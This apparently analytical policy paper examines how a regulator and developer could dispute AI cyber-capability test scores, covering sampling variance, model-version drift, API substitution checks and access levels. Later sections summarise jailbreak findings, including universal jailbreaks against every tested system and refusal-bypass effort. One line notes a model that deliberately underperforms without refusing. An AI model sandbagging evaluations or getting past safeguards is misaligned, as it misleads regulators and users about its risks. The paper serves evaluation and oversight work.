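### How one word changes a whole attempt

An agent reads its own earlier output at every step, so a small difference early on can change everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from a software repair task at temperature zero. Two runs of the same model matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the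 task.

Twelve set-ups, each run ten times on 500 tasks, produced 60,000 attempts. The gap between a set-up's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't reliably shrink it.

Some models' results vary much less between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate a computer, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks. The model fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and the other six in none. A developer therefore has to repeat its own test to measure random variation, rather than use a figure from somebody else's model.

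### No successes in ten, eight in a hundred

Suppose a model has an 8% chance of completing a particular attack on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent and the chance stays the same, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.08 of succeeding, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. The chance that a hundred all fail is only about 0.02%. A developer could therefore honestly report 0 successes in 10 attempts and a regulator 8 in 100, even if both used the same model, scaffold and token budget.

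The developer's result of 0 successes in 10 attempts doesn't prove that the model can't do the task. A model with a 26% success rate would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. If the success rate were 8%, the developer would need 36 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Even results that look quite different can be due to chance. In UK AISI's first report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version mentioned earlier completed it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell among the 20 attempts at random, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. AISI had better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because that version also completed a second network that no model had completed before.

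### Reporting the best of several attempts

The pass@k rule described earlier, also called best-of-k, raises a score with no change in the model. Over many sets of ten attempts at the 8% task, the average success rate will be 8%, but a tester who requires only one success per set will call the task solved 57% of the time.

If the logs show c successes in n attempts, anyone can work out what a best-of-k rule would have given for that task:

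pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For the regulator's 8 successes in 100 attempts, pass@10 is about 58%. So if the regulator picked ten of its own transcripts at random, there would be about a 42% chance that all ten were failures, as the developer's ten were.

The scoring rule can produce a gap as large as the one in the invented dispute. One model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If a regulator counted a task as solved after any success and a developer required all five attempts to succeed, their scores for the same runs would differ by 37 points.

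The effect is often smaller. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that attempted 87 tasks five times each and succeeded on 19.3% of its attempts. It solved 24 tasks (28%) at least once and 12 (14%) every time. In the *cua-speedrun* test, GPT-6 Astra averaged 87.2%, and its best-of-five score was 88.0%.

Counting an attack as successful if any of several attempts works can be fair when the attacker can retry unnoticed. If the first failure would set off an alarm, the success rate of a single attempt is the relevant measure. A regulator that scores its re-test by best-of-five has to score the developer's logs the same way before comparing the two.

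It's harder to defend the cherry-picking described earlier, in which a tester runs the whole suite several times and publishes one run. A regulator that wants to build a case could also do this by publishing the run with the highest result.

### How wide the interval should be

A confidence interval is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. To calculate one for a suite of tasks, a tester has to account for two kinds of variation: the model does better on some tasks than on others, and it may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next.

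Which of these matters depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's report on the statistics of AI tests, AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the tasks in the test) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider population of similar tasks). Benchmark accuracy is enough if the regulator reruns the same 71 tasks, but the regulator needs generalized accuracy if it uses a secret set from the same pool or makes a claim about cyber-attacks in general.

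With N tasks and R attempts at each, the variance of the average score is:

- for the same tasks: w / (N × R)
- for similar tasks in general: (b + w/R) / N

Here w is the average variance between attempts at the same task, and b is the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimated both for 16 models on 99 programming problems, and typically about three quarters of the variation was between problems. If the same holds for the developer's 20%, b is about 0.12 and w about 0.04, which gives these intervals:

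| Method | 95% interval around 20% |
|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy on the same 71 tasks | about 18–22% |
| Generalized accuracy on similar tasks | about 12–28% |
| Treating all 355 attempts as independent | about 16–24% |

The last method is simple, but it gives the wrong interval for both questions. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Pooling all the attempts gave intervals about twice as wide as they should be for the same problems and half as wide as they should be for new ones. Extra attempts at the same tasks hardly narrow the interval for new, similar tasks. Even with unlimited attempts at each of the 71 tasks, that interval would be about 12–28%, so a tester who wants a narrower one needs more tasks.

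These figures also help to set the tolerance in a fixed protocol. If both sides run the same tasks, the eight-point tolerance suggested earlier is generous, and an honest developer would almost never exceed it by chance. If each side gets a different secret set of tasks, about one honest developer in eleven would exceed it by chance.

The gap between 20% and 55% is too large to be chance, whether the two tests used the same tasks or different ones. Even with different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about seven points, so the 35-point gap is about five standard errors.

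The formulas are approximations, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites research showing that standard intervals are unreliable for tests with a few hundred items or fewer. UK AISI uses a bootstrap instead, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the results. For the suite in the dispute, it would work like this:

1. Draw 71 tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats.
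2. For each task drawn, draw five of its recorded attempts at random, again allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the score.
4. Do this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

This method accounts for both kinds of variation without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. But it fails for a result like 0 of 10, because every resample of ten failures is also ten failures. The interval would run from 0% to 0%, even though the true rate could easily be 8%. For a result like that, a court should ask for an exact calculation like the one that gave 26% above.

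### The records behind a score

A court can't check any of this from a percentage alone. It would need:

- the raw log of every attempt, including those that the testers left out of the final score;
- the number of attempts at each task, and the rule for when to stop;
- the rule for discarding or repeating attempts, and the date when somebody wrote it down;
- the scoring rule, such as the average or the best of five;
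- a confidence interval, with a statement of whether it covers these tasks or similar ones in general.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends labelling each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test, and recording which settings the testers tried and abandoned. Without these labels, a developer could see an alarming result and then call it a debugging run.

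A developer that made 12 attempts, discarded two because of "server problems" and reported 0 successes in 10 may have discarded its only two successes. A fair rule for discarding attempts applies whether or not they succeeded. For example, McFadyen and colleagues re-ran every attempt on their main benchmarks in which a single model response took more than 90 minutes.

Testers do need to discard some runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran coding agents 312 times on one machine-learning task and found that ten runs had broken the task's rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing those ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the gaps between the agents' averages. A dispute over a few discarded runs therefore matters much more when one side has reported its best result than when both have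 reported averages.

### Repeating an output or a success rate

A developer's lawyer might argue that a result is unreliable if nobody can reproduce it exactly. Exact reproduction means getting the same tokens again from the same model, software, prompt and random seed (the number that starts the random choices). For an agent, the computer under attack also has to respond the same way each time. Statistical reproduction means making fresh attempts under the same written procedure and getting a similar success rate.

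A proceeding should normally require evidence of how often the model succeeds. If a regulator replays one lucky success a hundred times, it gets a hundred successes and learns nothing about that rate. For this purpose, the 1,000 identical answers that Thinking Machines Lab got after fixing the variation in a model's outputs count as one answer.

Requiring exact reproduction could also make tests worse. A developer might set the temperature to zero to make its results look more repeatable, which could lower the model's score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, although another model did about equally well at both.

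The guide from the International Network notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. It makes more sense to require that a second team can follow the same procedure and get a score within the expected range than to require identical outputs, because hardly any test of a model on an ordinary commercial server would meet that stricter standard.

Exact reproduction is still useful when someone disputes a particular transcript. If the developer claims that the regulator edited a transcript or used a different model, a replay with the same seed could settle the dispute, provided the regulator made the original run in a repeatable mode. A simpler check is to run the recorded commands against a fresh copy of the target system. If they capture the flag, the attack works. That doesn't prove that the model wrote the commands, but it would make a success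 much harder to fake.

A regulator can get both kinds of reproduction by fixing a list of, say, 100 different seeds in advance and running the model in a repeatable mode. Each attempt can then be random in the ordinary way, and anyone with the same set-up can replay it. Xin and colleagues report overheads low enough that they are no longer much of an objection, at least for models and software that such a method supports.

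### What a single success proves

One success proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, once someone has checked that it didn't copy a leaked solution. But it proves much less about how often the model succeeds. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. If the regulator doesn't disclose how many attempts it made, the rate could be even lower. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts.

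A low success rate can still be dangerous when attempts are cheap. UK AISI paid about $10 per attempt on its capture-the-flag tasks. At that price, an attacker would spend an average of $125 for one success if 8% of attempts succeeded, and $1,000 if 1% did.

Whether the developer should have found the ability depends on how rarely the model succeeded and what further testing would have cost. Going from 10 attempts to 36 on one important task would have cost about $260, and would probably have revealed the ability if the model succeeded in 8% of attempts. If it succeeded in only 0.1%, the same chance of finding the ability would require about 3,000 attempts and $30,000 for that task alone, which is hard to demand for every task in a suite.

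How far a model gets in failed attempts also affects whether more attempts are worthwhile. In its first ten attempts at "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. A developer whose model regularly got that far but failed all ten attempts would have had good reason to run more. Ten attempts might have seemed enough if the model had stalled at the third step every time.

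## Whether the regulator tested the same model with the same access

The chance calculations assumed that both sides tested the same model, which nobody in the hypothetical dispute has shown. The regulator ran its test eight months after the developer, and a company can change a model several times in that period without renaming it. The regulator also had a helpful-only variant. If the model improved in the meantime, or if the regulator could do things with it that the developer's testers couldn't, the 55% is weaker evidence against the original test.

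### How a model changes under one name

A snapshot is one fixed set of weights, together with the settings with which a company serves it. Customers usually pay for access to a name, and behind that name the company can change:

- the weights, by training the model further;
- the precision of the weights, by storing each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run and sometimes worse;
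- the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message;
- the default settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers;
- the routing, which determines which server, or which of several models, handles a request.

UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, even without a new release. It tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the earlier one couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the network. The newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, which made it the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated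 networks.

People confused the two versions because they shared a name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend. Sceptics who had argued that Mythos Preview was no great advance on GPT-5.5 were roughly right about the version whose scores they had seen.

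A developer can make the same mistake with its own tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that outside evaluators test something too different from the final product. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI dealt with this for GPT-5 by giving outside assessors the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints. If the developer in the dispute got its 20% by testing an early checkpoint and then released a stronger one, its test was inadequate for the model it sold, and the regulator could prove this from dates and version numbers alone.

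Suppose instead that the developer tested the right version in January, trained the model further in May, and says that the regulator's 55% comes from the May version. The January test may then have been sound, but this raises the question of whether the developer properly assessed the May version. Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that if a deliberate change to a model makes an updated safety report necessary, a signatory must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment before making the changed model available. A developer that blames the gap on a silent update could therefore be admitting that it broke this rule.

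### Same weights, different results

A model can also get worse while its weights stay the same. In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which affected the API:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour.
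- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time, one evaluation showed that this instruction had cost 3%.

A regulator that tested through Claude Code in early April could have got a lower score than one that used the API, even though both used the same weights. Anthropic's own tests initially failed to reproduce the problems, so a regulator might not have noticed them either.

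Server faults can also affect the API. In August and early September 2025, three faults made several Claude models worse (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). One sent requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the models' output, and the third interfered with how the software picked tokens. The misrouting affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The routing was also "sticky", so an affected session stayed affected (Kellogg, *Anthropic full postmortem*, 2025). A long hacking attempt that started on the wrong server would probably have stayed there until the end. Anthropic's internal checks missed the faults, and the company found them only after many users had complained (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*).

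A fault of that size couldn't explain much of the gap in the dispute. Suppose 16% of the developer's attempts ran on the wrong server and all of them failed. A model that should have scored 23.8% would then have scored 20%, so the fault would account for about four of the 35 points. A fault that affected every request could lower the score more, but anyone reading the transcripts would be more likely to notice it.

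### Checking which model an API serves

A tester with only an API can't inspect the weights, but can compare the model's answers with answers from a known source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts from an API, and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. They measured the similarity of two answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token, and then calculated:

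D = (average similarity among the API's answers) + (average similarity among the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same model, D should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but an API answer and a trusted answer match at only 7. D is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 7) = 10. To see how large D can get by chance, the researchers calculated it many times for pairs of samples from the trusted copy.

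The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that somebody had compressed the model or added a hidden watermark to its text. In the summer of 2024, it showed that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave different answers from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than $1. The trusted answers can also be old answers from the same API, in which case the test shows whether the service has changed. A regulator testing a closed model needs this comparison, but it works only if somebody saved enough answers at release.

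Gao and colleagues' test has trouble with honest companies that serve one model in different ways. A host may choose another temperature or penalise repeated words, and the answers change although the model doesn't. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate such settings from a real substitution. The auditor runs the claimed model on its own computer, feeds it each answer that the API returned, and calculates:

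z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how improbable the answer's token t is under the claimed model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that measure at the same point. The auditor picks the temperature at which the z values add up to roughly zero, which cancels out the effect of most settings that shift every answer a little. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3. An answer from another model is more likely to contain tokens that the claimed model would hardly ever produce, so too many high values suggest a substitution.

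With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a host answered 10% of requests with another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. When Gao and colleagues' test and another older test were adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, they detected none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on.

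Even the new method did poorly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It detected none of the substitutions when 10% of the answers came from the substitute, and only 7% of them when a quarter did. This is roughly the case a regulator cares about, because quiet updates usually replace a model with a close relative, although an update would normally change all the answers.

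*API-TAIL* also needs the weights of the claimed model, which rules out most frontier models. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use questions near the limit of what a model can answer correctly. Asked for the birth year of an obscure botanist, for example, one model might consistently answer 1741 and another 1752. These stable answers, including the wrong ones, work as a fingerprint. The method detected all 155 substitutions in the main experiment and raised no false alarms in 16 control checks. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 services as inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. Checking GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once someone has recorded the reference answers.

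Compressed weights are harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of one small model. With a well-chosen question, 42% of answers revealed the compressed version, but with a poor one only 6% did, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

All these methods compare text, and a difference in text doesn't necessarily mean a difference in hacking ability. A new system prompt might change a model's style without changing its score. A dishonest developer could also recognise the check, which is why *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Capture-the-flag tasks look nothing like ordinary traffic, so a developer could in principle use one model to pass the identity check and another to answer the hacking tasks. In the invented dispute, a passed check would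 be decent evidence that the model hadn't changed much, and a failed one would be a reason to demand the developer's records.

### What deeper access does to a score

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the output, though the model may be a helpful-only variant. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internal numbers and fine-tune it (train it on chosen examples). White-box access gives the evaluator access to everything. The table shows the four arrangements that matter most for a re-test and the effect each would usually have.

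| Access | What the evaluator can do | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | Send prompts, with safeguards on and limits on speed | Too low, because refusals and interrupted attempts count as failures |
| API with a helpful-only variant | Send the same prompts without refusals or filters | Higher on tasks that the ordinary model refuses |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on examples of the task | Higher, though the training may add ability as well as reveal it |
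| Full weights | All of the above, and read or change the model's internal calculations | Potentially the highest, but too low if the evaluator sets the model up badly |

Deeper access mostly helps evaluators find abilities they would otherwise miss, but it can also correct a score that is too high. For example, an evaluator who can read the model's hidden reasoning might discover that the model copied the flag from a leaked file. Some access only makes a result more precise. An evaluator who can see the probability the model gives to each token can read off an 8% chance of a one-word answer instead of estimating it by asking a hundred times. That doesn't work for a long attack, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the target responds.

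How long evaluators have with the model also matters. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's Code, 20 business days is adequate in most cases. In a week, evaluators can usually run existing tests but can't build new ones or fix those that fail. A low score from a rushed outside test is therefore weak support for a developer's own low score.

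A helpful-only variant is trained differently from the released model, so its weights differ too. If the developer tested the released model and the regulator tested the helpful-only variant, the 20% and the 55% are scores for different but related models. The regulator can address this by running the developer's procedure on both. How to interpret a score that rises once the refusals are gone is a separate question about safeguards.

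A developer has a weaker excuse when the regulator had deeper access than when it used a later scaffold, because the developer has always had its own model's weights. If the regulator got 55% by fine-tuning the model, the developer could have done the same before release, so it can only object that attackers can't fine-tune the model. That objection is good for a closed model unless the developer sells fine-tuning to its customers, as Charnock and colleagues say happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service. Anyone with an account could then try what the regulator did, so the procedure belongs in P.

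Charnock and colleagues also match their levels of access to the Code's terms. On their reading, black-box access is "best practice" for outside evaluators, and grey-box access is "the state of the art". Their reading doesn't bind the AI Office, and the Code doesn't define access in such detail. But it would be odd to hold the developer's own staff to a lower standard, so a developer that tested only by prompting should be ready to explain why.

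### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone can test identical files. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23 and describes the release of the weights as still to come, so UK AISI and CAISI seem to have tested a hosted copy rather than downloaded weights.

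The institutes ran only some of their cyber evaluations because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't explain. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on a single benchmark, ExploitBench. The benchmark has 41 tasks on turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's code on the target. It also completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts.

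Anyone with enough computing power could repeat these tests on the published weights. But a different score wouldn't show that the institutes had made a mistake, because they don't report checking that the hosted copy matched the published weights. They updated the page on August 12, after the planned release date, and it still describes the evaluations as preliminary. If the institutes kept the model's answers, they could compare them with answers from the published weights, as Gao and colleagues describe.

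For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI was able to download the model's public weights and run them on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to rule out mistakes in its set-up. CAISI (2026) had made a similar check on DeepSeek V4 Pro, using one benchmark.

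The check is sensible but could miss subtle faults. One of the GLM-5.2 benchmarks was GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which the model scores about 91%. A badly broken server would fail it, but one with a fault that only sometimes disrupted long hacking attempts might not. Prompts also affect results when the model files are identical. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had written.

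Even one agency's results for one downloadable model can differ. CAISI's July 8 report scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 scores GLM-5.2 at 24%. If both scores came from the same model files, the difference must come from the set-up, the scoring or chance. That gap is small next to 35 points, but outsiders can look for the cause because the weights are open.

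### Records that would settle the question

The best evidence is a snapshot of the model the developer tested. If the developer still has those weights and the settings it used, the regulator can run its test on them, and any difference in results can't be due to a change in the model.

A cryptographic hash, a short code that a public formula calculates from a file, can prove that a stored file is the right one. The common formula SHA-256 produces a 64-character code, and changing a single weight changes the code completely. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, so the developer could safely send it to the AI Office on release day. If the Commission later used its power to demand the weights, it could recalculate the hash and compare the two codes.

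A matching hash doesn't prove that the developer's servers were running that file. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can certify what they are running. These would give much stronger proof than comparing answers, but they involve trade-offs between security and speed, and companies would have to adopt them.

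A hash of the weights also wouldn't have revealed any of the changes to Claude Code. To reconstruct a test, somebody would need:

- the hash and dates of use of every set of weights served under the model's name;
- the numerical precision, and the version of the software that ran the model;
- the system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and other settings;
- the routing rules, with a log of which version handled each attempt;
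- the safeguards that were active during the test;
- saved answers to a fixed set of prompts, for comparison with later versions.

The Code requires developers to keep some of this. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Whenever they update a safety report, they must add a changelog with a version number and date. The Code's transparency chapter also requires them to keep earlier versions of the model's general documentation for at least ten years, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

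All these duties concern documents, and none requires the developer to keep the model's weights. A signatory could keep a careful description of its cyber test until 2036 but delete the tested model as soon as it is retired. Because the Commission has years to impose a fine, the signatory may well have deleted the model by then, leaving no way to confirm the description.

The cost of storage is a poor reason for this omission. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, keeping one snapshot for ten years would cost $6,000. Better objections are that an extra copy could be stolen, and that old weights may need old software and chips to run as they once did. Keeping the copy encrypted and offline would remove much of the risk of theft, and the developer could store the serving software with it.

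### Who bears the doubt when the snapshot is gone

Even without the old snapshot, the regulator can help sort out the dispute by running the developer's original procedure on the current model, with 2.5 million tokens and the old scaffold. If the score is again close to 20%, an improved model probably isn't the main cause of the gap. If it is 45%, the model has probably changed a great deal. This check isn't conclusive because further training could have improved the model's use of long budgets without changing its score at 2.5 million tokens. Answers saved from the model's release would help rule that out.

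Who should bear any remaining doubt depends on what the regulator wants to do. What happened to an older version hardly matters if the regulator is demanding safeguards, but it can decide whether a fine for the January test is possible. Under the current rules, the developer should get the benefit of the doubt, because the Commission must prove an infringement and a developer that deleted old weights on a normal schedule did not breach any duty in Measure 10.1.

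That should change if the developer deleted the snapshot after the Commission had asked about it. When a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it out of a case, American judges can let the jury presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. A similar inference would be fair here.

If the regulator caused a gap in the evidence, the resulting doubt should count against the regulator. If it tested through another company's servers without recording the model version, or never saved its own settings, the developer can't be expected to reconstruct the test.

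A better rule would require developers to keep every released snapshot for as long as the Commission can impose a fine, and would presume that the model hadn't changed if they failed to. The developer decides when to update the model, and only it can store each version at release, so it can prevent doubt about changes far more easily than a regulator can resolve it later. Developers should still be able to rebut the presumption. Dated training records and saved answers might convince a court that the model improved in May, but the developer would then have to explain what testing it did before releasing the update.

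## Whether the re-test broke the safeguards or found a hidden capability

A high re-test score can have two explanations, even when the regulator and the developer tested the same weights. The regulator may have bypassed the model's safeguards and reached an ability that the developer had already reported, or it may have found an ability that the developer's tests hadn't shown. A headline like "Regulator gets AI model to break into company network" would fit either explanation.

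The difference matters because Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies both to assess systemic risks and to mitigate them. If the safeguards failed, the regulator has a case about mitigation, though the developer's capability tests may have been excellent. If the tests missed a capability, the case is about assessment, even if no user ever got past the safeguards. A template for safety frameworks that METR (2025) based on the EU's Code of Practice also covers them in separate chapters, "Mitigation effectiveness" and "Conducting rigorous evaluations".

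The regulator in the invented dispute used a helpful-only variant, so it didn't get past any safeguards. Its 55% result is therefore no evidence that the public version's safeguards are weak. The regulator would have to attack the public version to show that.

### The four combinations

| Had the developer reported the ability? | Did the safeguards hold? | Breach the re-test could support |
|---|---|---|
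| Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | Inadequate mitigation |
| No | Yes | Inadequate assessment |
| No | No | Inadequate assessment, and perhaps inadequate mitigation |

Suppose the developer had published a score of 55% itself and put filters on the model, and the regulator had got through the filters in an afternoon. The developer's capability tests would have been accurate, and asking for a bigger token budget wouldn't fix the filters. The regulator should ask how the developer tested them.

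Suppose the developer published a score of 20%, the helpful-only variant scores 55%, and the public version resists every attack the regulator tries. Perhaps nobody outside the company could have used the capability. But the developer chose its safeguards for a model it believed would score 20%, so it was lucky that they were strong enough. A regulator could still bring a case over the assessment, though the lack of harm might reduce the fine.

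When the developer missed the capability and the safeguards also failed, the first failure may have caused the second, because a developer that believes its model is harmless has little reason to build strong filters. In that case, the developer's assessment is probably mostly to blame.

The table assumes that the developer didn't know about any ability it didn't report. If the company had privately measured 45% and published 20%, its tests would have found the ability and its report would have left it out. That case would fall under the rules on misleading statements and incomplete information.

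### How refusals lower a capability score

A refused attempt usually counts as a failure. If a model would succeed on a share c of its attempts without refusals, and it refuses a share r of them regardless of difficulty, its measured score is:

S = c × (1 − r)

A model that would otherwise score 55% scores 20% if it refuses about 64% of attempts. Refusals alone could therefore produce the whole gap in the hypothetical dispute, even if both tests used the same budget and scaffold.

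The developer can use its logs to check whether refusals hid a score above the 40% threshold, without needing a helpful-only variant. Even if every refused attempt would have succeeded, the model's score without refusals can't exceed its measured score plus the share of attempts it refused. If the model scored 20% and refused 10% of attempts, it would have scored at most 30% at that budget, which is below the threshold. If it refused 40% of attempts, the limit is 60%, so the developer can't tell whether refusals hid a score above the threshold. This check misses a model that deliberately does poor work without openly refusing.

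In 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI compared several models on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* relays TechCrunch's reporting on the results. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

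SaferAI was right not to treat Opus 4.7's refusals as a low score. Counting each refusal as a failure would have made Opus 4.7 look close to harmless and GLM-5.2 look far more capable by comparison. When CAISI turned off some of the safeguards on Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, that model scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

Refusals do matter, though, when judging how dangerous a model is to the public. According to The Next Web, SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A strong model that reliably refuses harmful requests may be safer to offer than a weaker one that complies with them.

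### Why developers should test without safeguards

A model usually needs stronger safeguards if it crosses a capability threshold. If a developer tests the model with its safeguards on, gets a low score, and concludes that it doesn't need strong safeguards, the reasoning is circular, because the score may be low only because of those safeguards.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code expects independent outside evaluators, like other testers, to get the least restricted version of the model. Signatories must bring in these evaluators unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe, or they can't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts.

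Safeguards sometimes fail, and the helpful-only variant's score estimates what an attacker could get from the model when they do, though the attacker may lose some performance in breaking them. A developer might object that attackers never get the helpful-only variant, so its score lies outside P, the set of procedures the developer has to answer for, but this would be a good objection only if safeguards never failed.

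How well a developer can defend testing only the public version depends on what else it did. Withholding a helpful-only variant from its testers without good reason would breach the Code, as explained earlier. If it had no such variant, it could still have switched off its filters and counted the remaining refusals. Finding very few would give it a decent defence, but without that count it can't tell whether its 20% result reflected what the model could do or how often it refused.

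Government testers don't always remove every safeguard. System-level safeguards, such as filters that screen the conversation, sit outside the model, while model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the model itself. For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards but left the model-level ones in place in every version it tested. In its joint work with UK AISI on Kimi K3, CAISI also compared that model with American models whose system-level safeguards were off.

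A regulator's score from this arrangement may therefore still be too low. A developer that tested the same way can also cite the arrangement as a respectable precedent, at least if the developer checked how often the model refused.

### What governments have found about safeguards

A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of them in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web.

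As with higher capability scores, a regulator can't treat every successful jailbreak as a breach, because then every developer it tests might be in breach. How much effort the jailbreak took is a more useful measure.

AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours. AISI says the time needed is rising only for certain models and kinds of request. The comparison concerned biological misuse, so a developer couldn't cite it to defend its protection against hacking.

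Several hours is a big improvement, but it isn't much of an obstacle to a serious attacker. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, a jailbreak that takes five hours costs $1,000, and the attacker may be able to use it many times. But the developer of a closed model can spot suspicious use, ban the account and fix the weakness. A fair test of mitigation would measure how quickly the developer does this, as well as how long the safeguards lasted.

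Whether a model refuses also depends heavily on the kind of request. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 cyber requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. But it never refused during ten of ExploitBench's browser-attack tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 turns.

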